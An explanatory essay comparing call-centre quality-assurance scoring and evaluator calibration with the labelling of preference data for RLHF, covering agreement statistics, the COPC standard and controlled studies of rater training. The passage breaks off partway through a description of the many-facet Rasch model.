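# What call-centre quality assurance teaches about calibrating human feedback raters

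## How calls are scored and how preference data are labelled

In call-centre quality assurance, evaluators listen to a sample of the calls that a company or public agency handles and score each one against a written standard. They fill in a scorecard, which lists the items to judge and the rules for scoring them. The scores guide the coaching of agents, the workers who take the calls, and in many workplaces also affect pay and discipline. Evaluators score the same call differently, and some agents learn to raise their scores without doing the work that the score is meant to measure, which is known as gaming.

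Developers of language models buy human judgement in a similar form. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called preference raters compare or rate a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. The record of their choices is called preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes RLHF as one part of the later training that makes a language model useful. Another part uses tasks whose answers a program can verify, while RLHF mostly covers qualities a program can't check, such as style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Whether the call centre's remedies suit this work depends on how much the two jobs have in common, so this section follows one call and one label from start to finish.

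### One call

Services Australia, the government agency that handles welfare payments and child support, publishes its scoring procedure in enough detail to trace a call through it. Under its *Quality Contact Framework*, the first step is sampling, which depends on each agent's last six evaluations. In each four-week period, evaluators score one call for an agent who failed none of the six, two for an agent who failed one, and three for an agent who failed two or more. They also score three for agents in their first six months.

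*Making call center jobs better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020) surveyed unionised American call-centre workers and found an average of 33 calls a day. At that pace, an agent takes about 660 calls in twenty days, so three evaluations would give an audit rate (the share of a worker's output that someone checks) of less than half of one per cent. The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) warns that two calls a month are too few, because one tough call can skew the score. Chance can also distort results over six calls. An agent who falls short on one call in ten has about an 11% chance of failing two or more of six scored calls, enough to land in the most heavily checked group. An agent who falls short on three calls in ten has about a 12% chance of six clean evaluations and the lightest checking. Both figures assume that evaluators make no mistakes.

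The evaluator picks a recorded call at random or listens live to whichever call comes next. An earlier version of the procedure, Services Australia's *Quality Call Framework quality checking*, also limits the length of the calls that can be checked. Child support calls must last between 3 and 40 minutes, with some exceptions. The upper limit presumably saves evaluators' time, but it also excludes the longest calls, which may well be the ones where agents struggle most.

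Services Australia's *Quality Contact Standards* set out eight yes-or-no questions under the headings of customer experience, business outcomes and compliance. Each question has a list of criteria. Some are close to matters of fact, such as whether the agent asked the mandatory identity questions. Others, such as "demonstrating empathy" or "controlling the conversation", leave a good deal to the evaluator's judgement. In the earlier procedure, evaluators answer yes only if the call met every criterion under the question, and if they answer no, they must mark which criterion the agent missed. The question about handling a call efficiently has eight criteria, so under that rule two evaluators who agree on seven of them can still give opposite answers.

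The staff guidance that accompanies Services Australia's *Quality Contact Framework* requires feedback on every monitored call, and the agent receives an email with a link to the evaluation. The evaluator writes down what went well, how the agent met or missed the criteria, and what to correct. An agent who disagrees with an evaluation first raises it with a supervisor, according to the agency's *Quality Contact Framework quality checking*, and each business team sets its own process after that. The agency can leave a disputed evaluation out of its performance reports, but the record stays in the system.

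Call scores affect pay indirectly. The enterprise agreement between Services Australia and its staff lists learning, recognition and better accuracy as the purposes of call monitoring, and it requires yearly performance ratings to draw on a range of measures. An agent whose rating meets expectations ordinarily gets a 2.75% rise, up to the top of the salary band. An agent whose work falls short may go onto a support plan of up to eight weeks, which can include extra monitored calls, and then into a formal assessment that can end in demotion or dismissal. If an evaluator scores more than the set number of calls, the agency treats it as a breach of the agreement, unless the agent has had written notice of additional monitoring.

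*Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023) describes less restrained employers, which use recorded data to rate, rank and discipline workers. In the American survey, whose main round ran in December 2017 and drew 2,199 usable responses, 40% of workers said that someone listened to their calls for evaluation at least once a week. A quarter reported formal discipline in the past year, and 69% thought that monitoring served mainly to discipline. About 68% were eligible for individual or team performance pay, although nearly half said that individual performance made up less than 1% of their earnings. The respondents were reached through union mailing lists and made up roughly 5% of the workforce concerned, and workers with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But it is hard to explain by that alone why about 10% reported formal discipline at one company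 and around 30% at two others.

Evaluators are also checked in two ways. In calibration, several evaluators score the same call independently, compare their scores and agree on how the standard applies. At Services Australia, evaluators lose their accreditation if they don't complete a calibration activity within three months of being accredited. In the other check, "Check the Checker", a second accredited person re-scores a randomly chosen evaluation, usually once a year for an established evaluator. If the second person finds a mistake, the evaluator gets feedback, which may improve their later work, but the agent's original score stands.

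### One preference label

A preference label starts with a prompt, such as a question about a medicine, and two answers to it. In a typical case, the public dataset *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators received the prompt, both answers, and written guidelines with examples. The developers asked the data-labelling company Scale AI to have three to five people choose between the answers independently for each task. In 22% of the samples, their disagreements resulted in an overall preference of zero.

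Preference labels depend on guidelines more than the word "preference" suggests. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), workers generally get detailed instructions on which styles or values to put first. A label therefore reflects both the rater's own view and somebody else's rule, and nobody records how much of each. It resembles a scorecard item to the extent that the rater is applying the rule.

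Preference data usually record little about each judgement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) says an analyst typically has the prompt, the candidate answers, the rater's choice and often a timestamp. The *HelpSteer2-Preference* developers also collected written reasons, and they believed theirs was the first open general-purpose preference dataset to include reasons written by people. A call evaluation marks the failed criterion and attaches a note of explanation, which a later checker can dispute. A bare choice gives the checker little to dispute, and without knowing which rater made it, an analyst cannot test whether one rater differs from the rest.

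The developer then trains a reward model, a model that predicts raters' choices. It gives every answer a score, and the standard formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If the first answer's score exceeds the second's by d, the predicted chance that a rater picks the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being picked. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The correction is large when a rater picks an answer that the model gave a 12% chance, and small when the rater picks one it gave 88%.

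Suppose four raters compare the same two answers and three choose the first. Fitted to those four labels alone, the formula gives a gap of about 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% chance of choosing the first answer. The gap would be the same whether each rater was torn and would choose the first answer three times in four, or three were certain the first was better and the fourth was equally certain the second was. The usual method does not distinguish these cases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes it as treating disagreement as noise around a single fixed preference.

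In the last step, the developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Faulty labels can therefore affect answers to prompts that no rater saw. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, do not use a separate reward model, but *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that they also train on human preference data, so they do not avoid the problem of bad labels.

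Human labels can also be used to check machine-made ones. In the pipeline of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models produce "silver" labels and people produce a verified "gold" set. The developers test a reward model trained on silver labels against the gold ones, then look for more examples like those it gets wrong. Such a system uses fewer human judgements than one labelled entirely by people, but each judgement has more influence on the result.

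### The rater as judge and as worker

Like a call-centre evaluator, a preference rater judges somebody else's work against a written standard that never settles every case. But the rater is also in the agent's position, because somebody else pays for the labels, sets the pace and checks the output.

The roles of judge and worker need different remedies. Calibration helps judges who are trying to apply the standard but read it differently from their colleagues. Auditing is for workers, who may know the standard perfectly well but not make the effort. In labelling, audits use golden questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed into ordinary work. Calibration meetings do little for careless raters, who will probably read attentively for an hour while everyone is watching. Honest raters who fail a golden question don't learn from it how to weigh tone against accuracy, and they may learn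 to guess what the checker wants to see.

Call centres do not fully separate the roles of judge and worker either. Services Australia calibrates its evaluators because they judge calls, and re-scores some of their evaluations because they are also employees. But a call centre can usually tell which role it is dealing with, since one person took the call and another scored it. A preference rater fills both roles at once, and a wrong label does not show whether the rater misread the guidelines or never read them.

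The comparison also has a limit. Evaluators measure an agent's work after the conversation with the caller is over, so an error may be unfair to the agent but leaves the caller no worse off. A preference rater's labels are the work itself, so errors in them go straight into the product.

### Four faults

Random inconsistency is the least harmful problem. A rater sees the same two answers on Monday and Thursday and chooses differently, for no reason they can name. Repeating items without warning exposes this inconsistency, and adding raters reduces its effect. If three raters each have an independent 80% chance of being right, their majority is right about 90% of the time.

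More judgements do not help in the same way when evaluators consistently differ in strictness. If one evaluator fails every call that lacks a closing summary and a colleague accepts the omission, the agent's score depends on who listened. Scoring more calls with the same evaluator makes the score more precise but does not remove the bias. In preference labelling, the effect of strictness depends largely on the form of the question. A harsh rater who marks each answer out of five gives both lower marks, but when asked to pick the better of two will often choose the same one as a lenient colleague, because the harshness applies to both. Comparisons do not remove a bias towards some feature of the answers, so a rater with a fixed preference for length will repeatedly favour the longer one.

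Drift, or change over time, takes two forms. Rater drift is a change in how strictly or consistently a person applies a standard that has stayed the same. Scorecard drift is a change in the standard or the scoring rules, so that equal scores no longer mean equal quality. For example, Services Australia's earlier procedure lists five standards and its current one lists three, so a pass under one may not equal a pass under the other. Comparing raters with each other will miss drift if they all drift in the same direction, so detecting it requires people to score old items afresh. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes the hypothesis that shifts in the rater's own state explain some of what the standard method treats as noise, and lists the signs that would strengthen or weaken it.

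Careless or dishonest work is harder to spot because it can look like something else. A rater who clicks at random looks inconsistent. One who always picks the left-hand answer looks consistent if the order of the answers never changes, but random if the software shuffles it. A lazy call evaluator's safest course is to pass every call, since most calls deserve to pass and agents seldom dispute a pass.

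### Agreement and correctness

All four faults can lower reliability, the extent to which raters agree with one another or with their own earlier judgements. Validity is the extent to which those judgements measure what they are supposed to measure. *Call Calibration*, a page of US government guidance from 2012, says that after successful calibration a call will get the same result no matter who scores it. That would make the scoring reliable but not necessarily valid, because five well-calibrated evaluators can all pass a call in which the agent quoted the wrong benefit rate if none of them looks it up. PureCloud's *Calibration overview*, a help page for call-centre software, suggests also comparing evaluators' scores with an expert's, which gets closer to validity if the expert is right.

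Preference data have the same gap. If a confident wrong answer fools every rater, their agreement will be high. For some prompts, unlike in the case of the wrong benefit rate, no expert can supply the right choice, because the raters hold different views and each is entitled to theirs.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should ask whether labels are preferences at all before asking how to combine them, since people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the wording. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistency was systematic and went in particular directions, so collecting more labels will not average it out. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points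 on a 100-point scale. These large effects show how much the outcome depends on whose answers count, but they don't show that the filtered verdict is better, because a rater can be consistent and still be wrong.

Reliability is at least easy to measure, though the obvious measure misleads. Take two evaluators who each score the same 100 calls:

| | Second evaluator passes | Second evaluator fails | Total |
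|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First evaluator fails | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

They agree on 85 calls, and a manager might be content with 85%. But the first evaluator passes 90% of calls and the second 89%. If each handed out passes at those rates without listening, both would pass a call 0.90 × 0.89 = 80.1% of the time and both would fail it 0.10 × 0.11 = 1.1% of the time. They would agree on 81.2% of calls by luck. Kappa is the statistic that subtracts this luck:

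kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement here is (0.85 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812), or about 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The two figures differ because the pass rate is high. When nearly every call passes, two evaluators will agree on most of them by chance, which leaves little room for agreement above chance. If the evaluators had disagreed on the same 15 calls but had both passed 43 of the others and both failed 42, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.70. The failed calls show the disagreement more directly, since at least one evaluator failed 18 of the 100 calls but both failed only three.

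Kappa is somewhat unfair to evaluators in a good call centre, because each disagreement lowers it more when few calls are bad, by about 0.05 in this example compared with 0.02 in the even one. But raw agreement gives only the share of calls on which the scores match. Kappa comes closer to showing whether the evaluators can tell a bad call from a good one, which matters more for an agent who faces coaching or discipline over a failed call.

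Raw agreement in a call centre is therefore not comparable with raw agreement in preference labelling. If each rater picks the first answer about half the time, chance agreement is close to 50%, and raters who agree on 75% of pairs have a kappa of 0.50. That is well above the kappa of the two evaluators who agreed 85% of the time.

A low kappa does not show why evaluators disagree. The two evaluators in the table pass almost the same number of calls, so a difference in overall strictness is very unlikely to explain their disagreement. Kappa also cannot detect when two evaluators pass every call without listening. Their observed agreement and chance agreement are both 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined.

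## What standards, manuals and industry surveys say about calibration

When call centres want to find out why their evaluators disagree, they usually hold a calibration session. Consultants, software companies and trade magazines have published plenty of advice on running one and agree on most of the steps. Many of them sell services or software to call centres, and they offer very little evidence that the sessions work.

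### A calibration session

Gregoras (2026), in *What Is Call Calibration?*, a guide from the call-centre software company Voiso, recommends choosing ambiguous calls, on which reasonable evaluators differ, because easy ones produce agreement without revealing where the standard is unclear. Ambiguous calls suit a session meant to repair the scoring guidance, but they understate how well evaluators agree in ordinary work. Advice on the number of calls varies. The US government's *Call Calibration* suggests sending out five or six recordings before a session of at least an hour, while Gregoras would rather cover one or two properly.

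Each evaluator then scores the call alone, using the usual scorecard. Call Centre Helper's *How to Calibrate Quality Scores*, a trade-magazine article that draws heavily on the consultant Tom Vander Well, warns against filling in one scorecard as a group. Vander Well has found that the loudest people decide the marks and those afraid to disagree keep quiet. Gregoras considers independent scoring the most important rule. If the head of quality gives an opinion first, everyone else moves towards it, and their agreement shows little about how they would have scored the call alone.

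NiCE's *Viewing Results of a Calibration Flow*, a manual for widely sold call-centre software, describes two ways to compare participants' scores after they evaluate a call. If somebody had already evaluated the call, the program compares each participant's score with the original, so a participant who gives 90% where the original was 85% has a variance of +5%. If nobody had, it uses the participants' average, so someone who gives 75% when the average is 80% has a variance of −5%. The average includes the participant's own score, which makes the variance smaller, especially in a small group. For example, if two evaluators give 70% and 80%, each is five points from the average, although their scores are ten points apart.

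Neither method shows who is right. A practitioner's post on CustomerThink therefore recommends that a manager also score the calls and act as the standard. In the post's sample report, one evaluator's scores were the closest to the rest of the team's, but that evaluator had trouble with the "auto-fail" questions, where a single fault fails the whole call. Compared only with colleagues, this person would have looked like the best evaluator on the team.

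In the discussion, a facilitator asks the participants to explain their scores. Gregoras has sat through sessions where people spent forty minutes on whether the agent did well, when the useful question is why two trained people scored the same recording differently. Someone also needs the authority to settle disagreements, and Vander Well complains that calibration otherwise turns into endless debate. *Call Calibration* doesn't require everyone to agree on the final score, as long as they understand the criteria and apply them consistently to later calls.

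The session should end with a change to the written guidance. Vander Well keeps a running document of general principles, and gives the example of an item on apologising. A customer leaves a message and doesn't sound upset when an agent calls back, so the agent sees no need to apologise. Vander Well rules that the agent should apologise anyway, because the customer had to wait for the call. Evaluators can then apply the written ruling to every later call of the same kind. Gregoras adds that somebody should date each change and send it to everyone who scores calls. Every ruling shifts the standard a little, so without the dates an analyst looking back can't separate scorecard drift from a real change in the agents' work.

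According to Call Centre Helper, many call centres make the mistake of stopping there. Vander Well has seen evaluators say what the leader wants to hear in the session and then go back to scoring as they did before. Others in effect game the calibration, as agents game the scorecard, by scoring calls differently when they know those calls are up for calibration.

The article's remedy is to check evaluators' ordinary work. After each evaluator has scored at least 50 calls, the leader works out how often that person ticks each item and looks for differences of ten percentage points from the team. In one example, an evaluator was 10.2% less likely than the rest to credit agents with avoiding "dead air" (long silences). The leader can then ask that evaluator to be more lenient, although Vander Well cautions that the evaluator who differs is sometimes more accurate than the rest of the team.

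This check is useful because evaluators don't know which calls will count, but fifty calls are too few for a ten-point threshold. If the team ticks an item on 80% of calls, an evaluator who applies exactly the same standard still has about an 11% chance of ending up ten or more points away from the team. A scorecard with twenty such items would therefore produce about two false alarms per evaluator. The check also misses evaluators who tick an item equally often but on different calls. It would not have flagged the two evaluators in the earlier example, who passed 90% and 89% of calls but had a kappa of 0.20.

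### Total scores within five points

Call centres often judge a calibration session by how closely the evaluators' total scores agree. Gregoras describes agreement within five percentage points as a common working target. NiCE's *Calibration Report* shows managers which evaluators fall within ±5%, or within another limit the managers choose. *Call Calibration* suggests that a new team aim at first for overall scores within five points, or 10%, of each other and tighten the target in later sessions. None of these documents explains why five points is the right limit.

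The rule's main defect is that disagreements can cancel out. Take a scorecard with ten items worth ten points each:

| Item | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the identity questions | 0 | 10 |
| Confirmed the call-back number | 0 | 10 |
| Acknowledged the caller's frustration | 10 | 0 |
| Asked before putting the caller on hold | 10 | 0 |
| Six other items, all met | 60 | 60 |
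| Total | 80 | 80 |

The totals match exactly, but the evaluators disagree on four of the ten items. Since each passes eight items, they would agree on 68% by chance. They actually agree on 60%, which gives a kappa of −0.25. They would coach the agent quite differently. Yet two evaluators who disagreed on only one item would be ten points apart and would fail the test.

The rule is also easy to satisfy when most scores are high. Call Centre Helper describes the option of setting a standard simple enough for agents to score 100% nine times out of ten, which may be good for morale. Under that standard, an evaluator who gave every call 100% without listening would match a careful colleague exactly on nine calls out of ten.

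For this reason, Gregoras recommends comparing scores item by item, and suggests that a team short of time calculate agreement on the five most important items. The problem is more extreme in preference labelling. Two raters may choose the same answer, one because it is accurate and the other because it sounds friendly, and they will appear to agree completely if the data include only their choices.

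### The COPC standard

COPC, a consulting and certification firm founded in 1996, publishes a management standard for call centres that does not rely on the total score. The standard separates serious errors from the rest and requires call centres to test evaluators on each item.

COPC's white paper *How Quality Automation Delivers Real Business Value* (2021) explains the standard's three kinds of serious error. Customer-critical errors concern what matters most to customers, according to their feedback. Business-critical errors affect things like revenue and cost, and compliance-critical errors break laws or regulations, such as those on privacy. A call centre has to report its accuracy for each kind separately, because it may tolerate more errors of one kind than of another.

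COPC's *High Performance Management Techniques Student Manual* (2024) adds that a critical error, unlike a non-critical one, fails the entire call. The identity questions in the table above would plausibly be a compliance-critical item. If so, the first evaluator would fail the call for a compliance error that the second did not find, and their matching totals of 80 would no longer hide the difference.

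To choose the customer-critical items, the manual also recommends a special survey every six to twelve months, followed by a regression analysis to find which parts of the service are associated with overall satisfaction. This step is about validity, and the manual accordingly distinguishes calibration among evaluators from calibration between evaluators and the customer's point of view. The session procedure in most guides covers only calibration among evaluators.

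Release 7.0 of the standard also requires call centres to train evaluators and verify their minimum skills, according to *RevealCX*, COPC's page approving a scoring tool of that name. For staff in general, the manual recommends checking skills before hiring, before the person starts the work, whenever procedures change, and at least once a year.

COPC's survey report *Contact Center Quality Assurance* (2022) summarises Release 7.0's rule for calibration. At least once a quarter, a call centre must measure how closely everyone who scores calls matches "a reference or gauge" on each item. COPC uses "gauge" to mean a person or group with expert knowledge of the type of business concerned.

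The word comes from manufacturing, where a gauge is a measuring instrument. Before trusting measurements of, say, the width of a bolt, a factory may run a gauge R&R study, short for repeatability and reproducibility. Several workers measure the same bolts more than once, and an analyst splits the variation in the results into three parts:

total variance = variance between bolts + variance when one worker repeats a measurement + variance between workers

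If the last two parts are large, the factory can't tell a bad bolt from a bad measurement. In a call centre, the evaluators correspond to the instrument and the calls to the bolts.

Scorecard items are usually yes-or-no questions. According to iSixSigma, a quality improvement website, gauge R&R is for continuous quantities such as length and time, and an attribute agreement analysis based on kappa serves the same purpose for categories. The version in the statistics program JMP compares each rater with the other raters, with their own repeated judgements, and with a standard if the user supplies one.

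These comparisons help show why evaluators disagree. If an evaluator contradicts their own earlier answers, another ruling from the leader is unlikely to help much. An evaluator who answers the same way twice but differs from the gauge is probably applying a different rule, which a session can correct. If nearly everyone differs from the gauge on one item, the item may be badly worded or the gauge may be wrong. COPC's white paper recommends testing by item partly because this separates problems with evaluators from problems with the scorecard.

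The method works less well for calls than for bolts. An evaluator is more likely to remember an angry caller than a worker is to remember the width of one bolt, and may repeat the earlier score from memory, so the second scoring has to come much later. Comparing scores with a gauge also assumes that an expert can supply the right answer. That is reasonable for the identity questions but less reasonable for empathy, and for some preference labels no such expert exists.

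COPC has since revised the standard, and announced the new version in February 2026 (Colvin, 2026, *COPC Inc. Announces the New COPC Customer Experience (CX) Standard, Release 8.0*). All certifications will follow it from January 2027 (COPC, *Release 8.0 Frequently Asked Questions*). According to COPC's *Key Updates at a glance*, the requirements for training and verification now cover automated systems as well as people.

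### Claimed and measured agreement

In COPC's 2022 survey report, 89% of executives said their organisation had a calibration process for the people who score calls. About half said calibration was monthly and 27% said it was weekly, so most claimed to do it more often than the standard requires. The process was rated effective by 76% and very effective by another 10%.

When COPC itself assessed clients in the first quarter of 2021, however, it found that only about 25% of evaluators achieved good calibration as measured by kappa, according to its white paper from that year. Their departments had reported that all or nearly all of them were calibrated. Comparing the 25% with these reports is more informative than comparing it with the survey, because the reports and the measurement cover the same departments.

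The departments may have sincerely believed that their evaluators were calibrated. A manager may count an evaluator as calibrated for attending the sessions, or for staying within five points on the total, though the example above shows how little that can mean. Kappa can also be low despite high raw agreement when errors are rare, as critical errors usually are. According to the survey report, COPC's certification programmes find no critical errors in 86% to 98% of monitored transactions on average, depending on the kind of error. A manager looking at raw agreement could therefore consider the evaluators calibrated even if COPC, using kappa, did not.

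Rare errors cause a second problem, because a small test may not contain any. CustomerThink recommends testing agreement on at least ten calls. If 2% of calls contain a compliance error, ten calls picked at random have about an 82% chance of containing none, and the test then can't show whether evaluators recognise such errors. Testing for rare errors requires either many more calls or a sample chosen to include some calls with errors.

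The white paper does not give the number of clients, evaluators or calls behind the 25%, how COPC chose the calls, or what kappa counted as good. The threshold could change the result a great deal. Gregoras cites a widely used scale on which kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial", but suggests a minimum of 0.80 where scores have serious consequences. An evaluator at 0.70 would be well calibrated only by the first of these criteria. The clients are also unlikely to be typical. Companies that pay for an assessment may already suspect a problem, or they may care more about quality than most, and these would bias the figure in opposite directions.

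COPC also has a commercial interest in a low figure for human agreement, which helps to sell assessments and scoring software. The firm offers a one-week assessment that covers calibration, among other things (*Quality Benchmark Review*), and approves scoring software such as RevealCX. The white paper promotes automated scoring, partly on the ground that it makes calibration among human evaluators unnecessary, and its sample budget cuts a team of 20 evaluators to four. In *AI Quality Monitoring in Contact Centers*, also from COPC, McNair and Webber (2026) still want people to calibrate the automated system against real outcomes.

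The survey has weaknesses of its own. More than 900 executives took part in COPC's surveys between September and December 2021, but the report doesn't give the number who answered the calibration questions. It also gives inconsistent figures for the share of organisations that analyse their results for common errors, with 95% in the summary and 90% in the chart. Executives are also poorly placed to judge whether evaluators agree. The report finds that organisations overestimate how often they solve a customer's problem at the first contact, compared with what customers say.

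Many call centres may therefore overstate how well calibrated their evaluators are. Vander Well's account of evaluators who score differently after the session supports this, and the five-point rule would hide much of the disagreement. The 25% figure is too poorly documented to serve as an estimate of how large the problem is across the industry.

### Missing before-and-after figures

Standards and manuals are decent evidence of what call centres do, or at least what they are supposed to do. For example, CMS, the agency that runs the American health insurance programme Medicare, requires its contractors to submit calls for calibration sessions by set dates, and even specifies what happens when a date falls on a weekend. Such a detailed rule shows that the sessions matter to the agency, but not whether evaluators agree more after them.

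None of these documents gives figures for evaluators' agreement before and after calibration, and no call centre appears to have published any. The closest are client stories in COPC's brochure. At an American electronics retailer, customer satisfaction rose by 33 points after a review by COPC. A luxury car maker had been reporting high quality scores while its customers were unhappy. After it redesigned its quality process, the share of issues it resolved rose by more than 20 points and its overall quality by 30 points in 90 days.

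These results are for customers and agents, not evaluators. The clients changed much more than calibration, there is no comparison with similar companies that changed nothing, and COPC picked the stories for an advertisement. If the car maker scored calls differently after the redesign, some or all of its 30-point gain could also be scorecard drift.

Without such figures, even simple questions, such as how often to calibrate, have no firm answer. COPC's standard requires calibration every quarter, while Gregoras recommends sessions at least monthly. Gregoras reports that agreement declines between sessions at some call centres that calibrate quarterly, but gives no numbers. Gregoras also claims less for calibration than most sources do, describing it as a prerequisite for better service that affects customers only indirectly.

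A call centre could test fairly cheaply how calibration sessions affect agreement between evaluators. All its evaluators would score a random set of recorded calls, half the evaluators would attend sessions, and then everyone would score a fresh set without knowing which calls were part of the test. The half that attended no sessions would show how much agreement changes through practice alone.

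## Controlled studies of rater training and rater drift

Psychologists and exam boards have run experiments similar to the one call centres have not published. Their raters judge videos of employees or exam scripts instead of calls, but must also apply a written standard in the same way as their colleagues.

### Frame-of-reference training

A frame-of-reference training session may take about 45 minutes. The trainer reads out the definition of each quality on the rating form and describes good and poor behaviour. The trainees then score a practice video and discuss their scores, and the trainer gives them the expert scores and explains the reasons for them. Afterwards, researchers ask the trainees to score new videos alone and compare the results with scores that a few experts settled beforehand. In a call-centre calibration session, by contrast, the correct score often emerges only from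 the discussion.

*Rater training for performance appraisal*, a 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt, compared frame-of-reference training with three other methods: warning raters about common errors such as leniency, explaining the qualities on the form, and teaching raters how to observe and take notes. Frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations on average. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies and found an average improvement of 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and about 69% by the second. The second estimate is probably more reliable because it is based on far more evidence.

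The size of the gain also depends on how researchers measure accuracy. Roch and colleagues found one of the largest improvements in Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts' scores across the people being judged. Suppose experts give three calls 60, 70 and 80, and an evaluator gives them 70, 80 and 90. The correlation is perfect, although every score is ten points too high. This evaluator can tell which call is better, which is all a pairwise preference label requires. But if the pass mark is 75, the evaluator passes two calls and the experts pass only one.

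Much of the gain from rater training may come from practice. In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) argue that weak control groups in earlier studies made improvement too easy to show. With a more rigorous control group, they found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and that feedback on those ratings improved it further. The content of the training made raters agree more with one another but left them no more accurate than the control group. A call centre that holds long discussions of a few calls may therefore be spending its time on the less useful part of the training.

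In *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019) had 85 psychology students rate an office worker's job performance on video before training, just after it and a month later. Three experts had agreed on an overall score of 4.9 out of 9. The students who received frame-of-reference training were 0.6 points away from the experts' score at first, 0.4 just after training and 0.2 a month later. An untrained group was 0.9 points away at first and 0.8 at both later ratings.

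Students who learned only about rating errors raised their score on a test of such errors from 2.7 to 7.7 out of 10, but their ratings came no closer to the experts'. Raters can apparently learn to name a bias without learning to avoid it. One weakness of the experiment is that students joined groups according to when they were free, not at random, and some groups' ratings were closer to the experts' from the start. Another is that the comparison used overall scores, so errors on separate items could cancel out, as they can under the call centres' five-point rule.

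The gains from training can last at least two weeks. Gorman and Rentsch (2016), in *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training*, found that trained raters were still closer to the experts after two weeks without using what they had learned. An experiment in *Frame of reference rater training issues* also found better accuracy after a two-week delay. Sulsky and Day (1994), in *Effects of Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy Under Alternative Time Delays*, randomly assigned 150 people to training or a control group and found that even over two days the results varied with the delay and the measure of accuracy. None of these experiments followed raters for three months, the longest gap between sessions that COPC's minimum allows a call centre.

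The method may also help professionals less if they already know the work. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them assess trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect, although a study of this size could easily miss a moderate one.

### What a meeting adds

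Exam boards in England use a procedure closer to the call centre's. Before marking starts, examiners practise on sample scripts and attend a standardisation meeting, where a senior examiner explains how to apply the mark scheme. Raikes, Fidler and Gill (2009), in *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?*, tested whether the meeting was necessary.

Researchers recruited 24 psychology examiners, half new to the work and half experienced, and randomly assigned half of each group to a meeting. All the examiners marked practice answers, received a team leader's marks with written explanations, and discussed a last practice batch with the team leader by phone. The researchers measured how far each examiner's marks were from the team leader's before and after.

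On essay questions worth 12 marks, the average gap before standardisation was about 2.1 marks. Afterwards it was 1.8 for new examiners who had attended the meeting and 1.5 for those who had not. Experienced examiners ended at 1.5 with the meeting and 1.6 without. On two-mark questions, the meeting helped by only about 0.04 of a mark. On a four-mark question, everyone got worse, especially the new examiners who had attended, which suggests that a meeting can spread misunderstandings as well as correct them.

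The differences between groups are less certain than the significance tests suggest. The tests treated thousands of marks as independent observations, but the marks came from only about two dozen examiners, and an examiner who is harsh on one essay will tend to be harsh on the next. Still, the results give little reason to think a meeting adds much to practice and written feedback. They don't show how much standardisation as a whole achieved, because every examiner received some form of it. Marking also improved on similar questions that the training had not covered, but practice alone could explain part of that improvement.

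*'Tools for the trade'* (Greatorex, Baird and Bell, 2002) describes an experiment on who should settle disagreements. History examiners attended a meeting where the principal examiner decided how to apply the mark scheme, a meeting where the group decided together, or no meeting. The groups showed no significant difference in reliability afterwards. According to the abstract of AQA's *What makes marking reliable*, which covers the same experiment, all the examiners had the mark scheme and examples of marked work, so the meetings had less to add.

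In a survey after the experiment, 35 examiners still rated the usefulness of meetings at an average of 6.25 out of 7, the same as the mark scheme. Those who had not attended a meeting gave the highest average, 6.6. People who do the marking can believe in a meeting that makes no measurable difference, which is a reason to discount the COPC survey in which most executives called their own calibration process effective.

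Beginners may benefit more from training than experienced raters do. Raikes and colleagues cite a study of mathematics and physics marking in which a meeting improved accuracy on the more complex questions much more for graduates with no teaching or marking experience than for experienced examiners. But the graduates might have improved as much with another method. *Standardisation methods, mark schemes and their impact on marking reliability* (2014) reviews several studies in which moving the training online made it quicker and cheaper and did not appear to harm accuracy.

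The choice of examples can also change how strict markers are. In another experiment that Greatorex and colleagues describe, English examiners who received examples from the middle of each mark band became stricter than those who received examples from the bottom. Presumably the first group treated the mid-band example as the minimum for that band. A call-centre trainer who illustrates "demonstrating empathy" only with excellent calls could have the same effect.

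### Separating severity from difficulty

Exam boards keep checking markers after training. Before marking begins, senior examiners agree on marks for a set of scripts. Staff or software then mix copies into each marker's queue without revealing which scripts are checks. Golden questions for preference raters work the same way. To detect drift, the board uses scripts of known quality throughout the marking period, or asks markers to score some of last year's scripts again.

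A raw average cannot show whether a marker is strict, because the marker may have received weak scripts or hard questions. The many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimates these influences separately. For a pass-or-fail item on a call scorecard, it has this form:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = B − D − C

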